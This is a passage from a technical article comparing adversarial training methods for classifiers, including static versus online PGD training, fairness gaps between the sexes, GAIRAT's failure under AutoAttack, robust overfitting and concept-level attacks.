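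Static training used PGD against a frozen ordinary model to make ten altered copies of the training data, then trained a new model on the originals and the copies together. Online training ran PGD against the current model at every step. The attacks could change six numerical columns, including age, capital gains and weekly working hours, but not the categorical columns. Here ε is measured in standard deviations of each column.

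The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. Guessing scores 50%. Each attack was run afresh against the model in that row.

| Model | Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 78.27 | 73.77 | 68.58 | 62.75 |
| Small network | Static | 78.61 | 34.12 | 13.17 | 4.45 |
| Small network | Online | 77.53 | 76.61 | 75.55 | 74.20 |
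| Logistic | Ordinary | 76.45 | 73.08 | 68.82 | 64.12 |
| Logistic | Static | 69.56 | 54.98 | 40.38 | 29.58 |
| Logistic | Online | 74.02 | 73.28 | 72.54 | 71.88 |

The static network scored best on clean data and by far the worst under attack. At ε = 0.3 it scored 4.45%, compared with 62.75% for the undefended network. Its ROC score fell to 2.4 out of 100, where guessing scores 50, so the attack made the network rank almost every low earner above almost every high earner.

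Rivas and Frank do not explain the collapse. The small network's results fit the capital-losses example, in which the model keeps its clean accuracy but a fresh attack reverses the scores. The logistic classifier also lost seven points on clean data, perhaps because a linear model could not fit the altered copies without changing its answers on the originals.

The experiment covers only one dataset and one way of making the copies. Rivas and Frank ran everything with three random seeds but kept only averages for the static models, so readers cannot check how much those runs varied. The online network's scores at ε = 0.3 varied by well under one point, so chance is unlikely to explain a 70-point difference. Rivas and Frank also did not filter the copies by similarity to the training data. Some copies were certainly implausible, since the attack could change a person's years of education without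 changing the named degree.

In online training, the attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a column by at most 0.1 even though its stated limit was 0.3. The models still held up when the test attack moved columns by 0.3, so they had learned to resist larger changes than those they trained on. But the test attack was also PGD, with one random starting point, and a stronger attack might lower the 74.20%.

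### Did online training narrow the gap between the sexes?

Rivas and Frank also measured group fairness, mainly as the share of men the model predicted to be high earners minus the same share for women. They excluded the sex column from the model's inputs, so no record was a discriminatory instance for sex, but the gap on clean data was still more than 18 percentage points.

The table gives the small network's results. The gap among high earners is the share of high-earning men whom the network correctly identified minus the same share for women. A negative gap is in women's favour.

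| Training | Gap in predictions, clean | Gap in predictions, ε = 0.3 | Gap among high earners, clean | Balanced accuracy, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.64 | 24.22 | 7.99 | 62.75 |
| Online | 18.30 | 18.89 | 8.74 | 74.20 |
| Online with a limit on the gap | 10.04 | 9.59 | −8.70 | 71.09 |

An attack widened the ordinary network's gap by 5.58 points. Online training removed 89.5% of that increase but hardly changed the gap on clean data. This is expected of a method that keeps predictions stable, because stable predictions preserve any existing gap.

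To reduce the gap on clean data, Rivas and Frank added a penalty to online training that raised the loss when the squared difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women exceeded a threshold τ. With τ = 0.015, the averages could differ by about 12 points without penalty. This roughly halved the gap in predictions and lowered balanced accuracy under attack by about three points.

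The limit also reversed the gap among high earners. On clean data, the share of high-earning men the network identified fell from 63.45% to 52.25%, while the share of high-earning women it identified rose from 54.72% to 60.95%. Most of the change in overall predictions came from men. The share of all men predicted to be high earners fell from 26.74% to 20.30%, while the share of all women rose only from 8.44% to 10.26%.

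A formula for the overall share shows how this can happen. If a fraction π of a group are high earners, the share of the group that the model predicts to be high earners is

π · t + (1 − π) · f

where t is the share of high earners it identifies and f is the share of other people it wrongly labels as high earners. Two groups can have the same total with very different values of t. If half of each group are high earners, a model that labels all of them correctly among men and labels exactly the wrong half among women predicts 50% for both groups.

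A tighter budget of 0.005 reduced the gap in predictions under attack to 2.91 points, but widened the reversed gap among high earners to 22.50 points and lowered balanced accuracy to 66.95%. The gap among high earners varied by about five points between runs, so its exact size at any budget is uncertain, but at τ = 0.015 it favoured women in all three runs of the network under attack. A developer who retrains for robustness therefore needs to measure each kind of fairness separately, before and after retraining.

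### Other types of change

Results under PGD are weak evidence of how a classifier will handle attacks that permit different changes. Suppose a label is +1 or −1, one strong feature equals the label, and each of 100 weak features averages 0.2 times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. One attacker may move every feature by 0.2, which cancels the signal in all the weak features but only lowers the strong one from 1 to 0.8. Another attacker may change any features by a total of 2, which can reverse the strong feature but only lowers the average sum of the weak features from 20 to 18. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists only the first attacker, and one that adds up the weak features resists only the second.

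In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that a trade-off between robustness to different types of change is unavoidable in a simple statistical model. None of the image classifiers they trained against several types at once was as robust as classifiers trained against each type separately. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because it produced networks whose gradients were of little use for generating attacks.

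A model can also fail against a different attack that is allowed exactly the same changes. PGD usually lowers the probability of the correct class, whereas the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack raises the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the correct one. Both can work within the same limit on how much each pixel can change. If a model resists PGD but fails under CW within that limit, PGD missed some of the model's errors and the model was never robust to changes of that size.

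### Weighting by distance to the decision boundary

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a clear case of this failure. A network has limited capacity, so GAIRAT concentrates online training on the images that are easiest to attack. It measures how close an image is to the decision boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. With at most K steps, the weight is

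w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

where λ shifts the curve. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image that takes three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that takes five gets 0.50, and one that takes seven gets 0.02. GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1.

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that about four-fifths of CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2. That paper and *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* both tested GAIRAT against attacks it had not trained on, and each proposed a replacement. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that ResNet-18 classified correctly, with ε = 8/255 for every attack. The first three rows are from the first paper and the others are from the second.

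| Method | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
| Local reweighting | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |
| Equal weights | 84.86 | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| Margin weights | 84.52 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| TRADES, equal weights | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
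| TRADES, margin weights | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |

In both studies, GAIRAT gained five or six points under PGD but lost at least eleven under AutoAttack. In the second row, the model resisted PGD but not AutoAttack on nearly a quarter of all test images, or about two-fifths of the images on which it resisted PGD.

#### Why did GAIRAT fail under other attacks?

Gao and colleagues argue that which images are vulnerable depends on the attack. When they ranked the 50,000 training images by vulnerability, the top 10,000 under PGD were not the same as the top 10,000 under CW. Training that weights images by their vulnerability to PGD can therefore give too little weight to images that CW would easily attack.

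A mismatch between the training and test attacks can't fully explain GAIRAT's weakness against CW, because it still did badly when Gao and colleagues trained it on CW examples. They attribute this to GAIRAT's weighting formula, which counts PGD steps and is unsuited to other attacks.

Counting steps is also unreliable for PGD itself. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* describes an image that PGD failed to turn into an adversarial example in 50 steps because it stopped making progress after about 14. A version of PGD with momentum and adjustable steps succeeded at about the same step. GAIRAT would have treated the image as one of the safest. The paper suggests that GAIRAT's high score under PGD probably reflects obfuscated gradients, which mislead the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

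#### Local reweighting and probabilistic margins

Local reweighting, Gao and colleagues' method, makes both a PGD and a CW version of every training image and gives each version its own weight:

w = 2 · √(1 − V)

For the PGD version, V is the probability of the correct class. For the CW version, V is that probability minus the highest probability of any wrong class. A PGD version with a correct-class probability of 0.36 gets a weight of 1.6, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.2. If both weights are very small, the clean image gets some weight instead, so every image still contributes to training.

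Local reweighting beat equal weights under PGD and CW, but it had trained on both attacks. Under AutoAttack, the only attack in the test that it had not trained on, it scored 48.60% compared with 48.57% for equal weights. On a larger network, equal weights were slightly ahead, at 46.21% to 46.13%. These results show that local reweighting avoids GAIRAT's failure, but they don't show that it improves robustness to new attacks.

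*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* replaces the step count with a margin, the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class:

m = p(correct) − max p(wrong)

A positive margin m means the network still classifies the attacked image correctly. The weight is 1 / (1 + exp(γ(m − β))), rescaled within each batch, where γ sets how steeply the weight falls as the margin increases and β sets the margin around which it falls.

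With plain adversarial training, margin weights recovered most of what GAIRAT had lost but still did worse than equal weights under CW and AutoAttack. With TRADES, margin weights did better than equal weights under all the attacks, but accuracy on clean images was about two points lower. This may be because the TRADES settings made the weights much less uneven. The plain version used γ = 10 and β = −0.5, which gives an image with a margin of −0.5 about 120 times the weight of one with a margin of 0.05. The TRADES version used γ = 2 and β = 0, which reduces that ratio to about 1.5. TRADES also keeps an equally weighted loss on clean images, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered more.

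Focusing on vulnerable inputs makes more sense when the attacker does the same. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* considers an attacker who chooses inputs with small or negative margins more often. A standard adversarially trained network had 53.38% accuracy under the usual attack but 19.78% against this attacker. Weighting each training example by exp(−αm), where m is the margin and α is a positive constant, raised accuracy against this attacker to 23.62% and left accuracy under the usual attack about the same, at 54.10%. However, the attacker chose inputs using the same margin that the training method used for its weights. The benefit might be smaller against an attacker who finds weak inputs another way.

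### Robust overfitting

A model can also overfit when every adversarial example is new and the test uses the same attack as training. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images typically peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. It then fell while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They saw this on several datasets and found that stopping training near the peak achieved most of the gains claimed for newer training methods.

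Gao and colleagues report results for TRADES at epoch 60, when the learning rate first fell, and at epoch 100. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 78.90 → 83.15 | 53.26 → 52.62 | 48.15 → 47.80 |
| TRADES with GAIRAT's weights | 78.55 → 82.19 | 60.90 → 58.17 | 35.29 → 33.24 |

Clean accuracy rose by about four points, so a developer who watched only that measure would have continued training. Robust accuracy fell slightly with plain TRADES, which Gao and colleagues describe as less prone to this problem than plain adversarial training, and fell further with GAIRAT's weights. This may be because concentrating on fewer images makes them easier to memorise, but the comparison is too limited to establish this.

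Researchers disagree about why adversarial training is so prone to overfitting. One possible explanation, from Dong and colleagues, is that as training continues, the network begins to fit label noise, because the labels no longer quite match the altered images. With static augmentation, the network also trains on the same altered inputs in every epoch, which should make them easier to memorise than examples that change each time.

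### Attacking concepts instead of labels

Training on examples that expose errors in how a network reaches its answers might protect it against more attacks. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, tried to expose these errors by attacking rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign."

The method attaches small linear classifiers to the hidden layers of a trained network to detect concepts such as "red" and "octagonal". It then turns a rule, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", into a formula whose value runs from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For example, the value of "red and octagonal" is the smaller of the two concept scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.8. An ordinary gradient attack can then lower the value of the whole rule. The attack might produce an image in which the network detects red and an octagon but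 no stop sign.

Dankworth and colleagues retrained five kinds of network on clean images mixed with these examples and tested them on PGD examples, which the networks had not trained on. As a control, they also retrained networks on examples that made the rules more true. They used MNIST, a set of traffic signs, and a biased version of the traffic signs in which a small coloured rectangle indicated the class. The table gives the F-measure on PGD examples, averaged from their results for the five networks.

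| Data | No retraining | PGD examples | Rule-breaking examples | Rule-following examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Biased traffic signs | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Retraining on rule-breaking examples gave much of the improvement on PGD examples that retraining on PGD examples gave. But the control did almost as well, so the improvement seems to come mainly from training on altered images in general. Whether the examples broke or followed the rules made even less difference on clean images from the biased set, where the average was 0.953 after retraining on rule-breaking examples, 0.946 after retraining on either PGD examples or the control, and 0.526 without retraining.

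It is also unclear whether Dankworth and colleagues made new PGD examples against each retrained network. Some scores look too high for a fresh attack. After PGD retraining, three of the five MNIST networks had the same F-measure on PGD examples as on clean images, to three decimal places. The traffic-sign networks averaged 0.86 at ε = 0.3. If both use the same pixel scale, that ε is nearly ten times the limit at which the best CIFAR-10 classifiers still fail on a quarter of images. If the examples came from the original networks, the test shows that the retrained ones can handle old PGD examples. As Rivas and Frank's static network illustrates, that may be weak evidence that they can handle new ones.

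### Would a similarity filter reduce attack overfitting?

None of these studies retrained one model on filtered examples and another on unfiltered ones, then attacked both afresh, so it is still unclear how a similarity filter affects attack overfitting.

A filter could help by removing examples that carry marks of the attack. In the capital-losses example, nearly every real record has a value of exactly 0, so a discriminator could learn to reject any record with a value of 0.1 or −0.1. Training would then exclude the altered copies whose values revealed their labels. Plausible failures may also depend less on a particular attack, since the model would often make the same errors on real inputs. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, adding on-manifold examples to ordinary ones improved accuracy under every unfamiliar attack tested. However, that method kept the ordinary examples, which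 a filter might discard.

A filter could also make the problem worse, because it leaves fewer examples, covering fewer kinds of change, and these are easier to memorise. GAIRAT, which selects by distance to the decision boundary rather than by resemblance, gave most of its training images little weight, and its robustness under other attacks fell sharply. A steep weighting by resemblance would concentrate training in a similar way, on examples that may be even less informative about attacks off the manifold.

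Many filters would probably remove few examples like those in Rivas and Frank's experiment. Each record has seven entries of 1 for its categories and six rescaled numerical columns, so its typical length is about √13, or 3.6. Changing all six numerical columns by 0.1 moves the record by 0.1 · √6, or about 0.24, so the cosine similarity between the record and its altered copy is at least 0.997. With changes of 0.3, it is still about 0.98 or higher. A cosine threshold of 0.95 would keep nearly all of these copies, including any whose small shifts revealed their labels.

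The stronger argument is that a filter doesn't address why the static network failed. Its examples targeted an earlier version of the model, and selecting examples that resemble the training data doesn't change which version they target. Generating new examples during training addresses this problem, and a developer who wants plausible examples can require plausibility in each new search.

The same problem affects fairness tests, such as ADF's test on comments generated against the original model. To find out whether the unfairness has moved elsewhere, a developer would have to rerun the search on the retrained model with the same time limit and starting records, and preferably also with a second search method.
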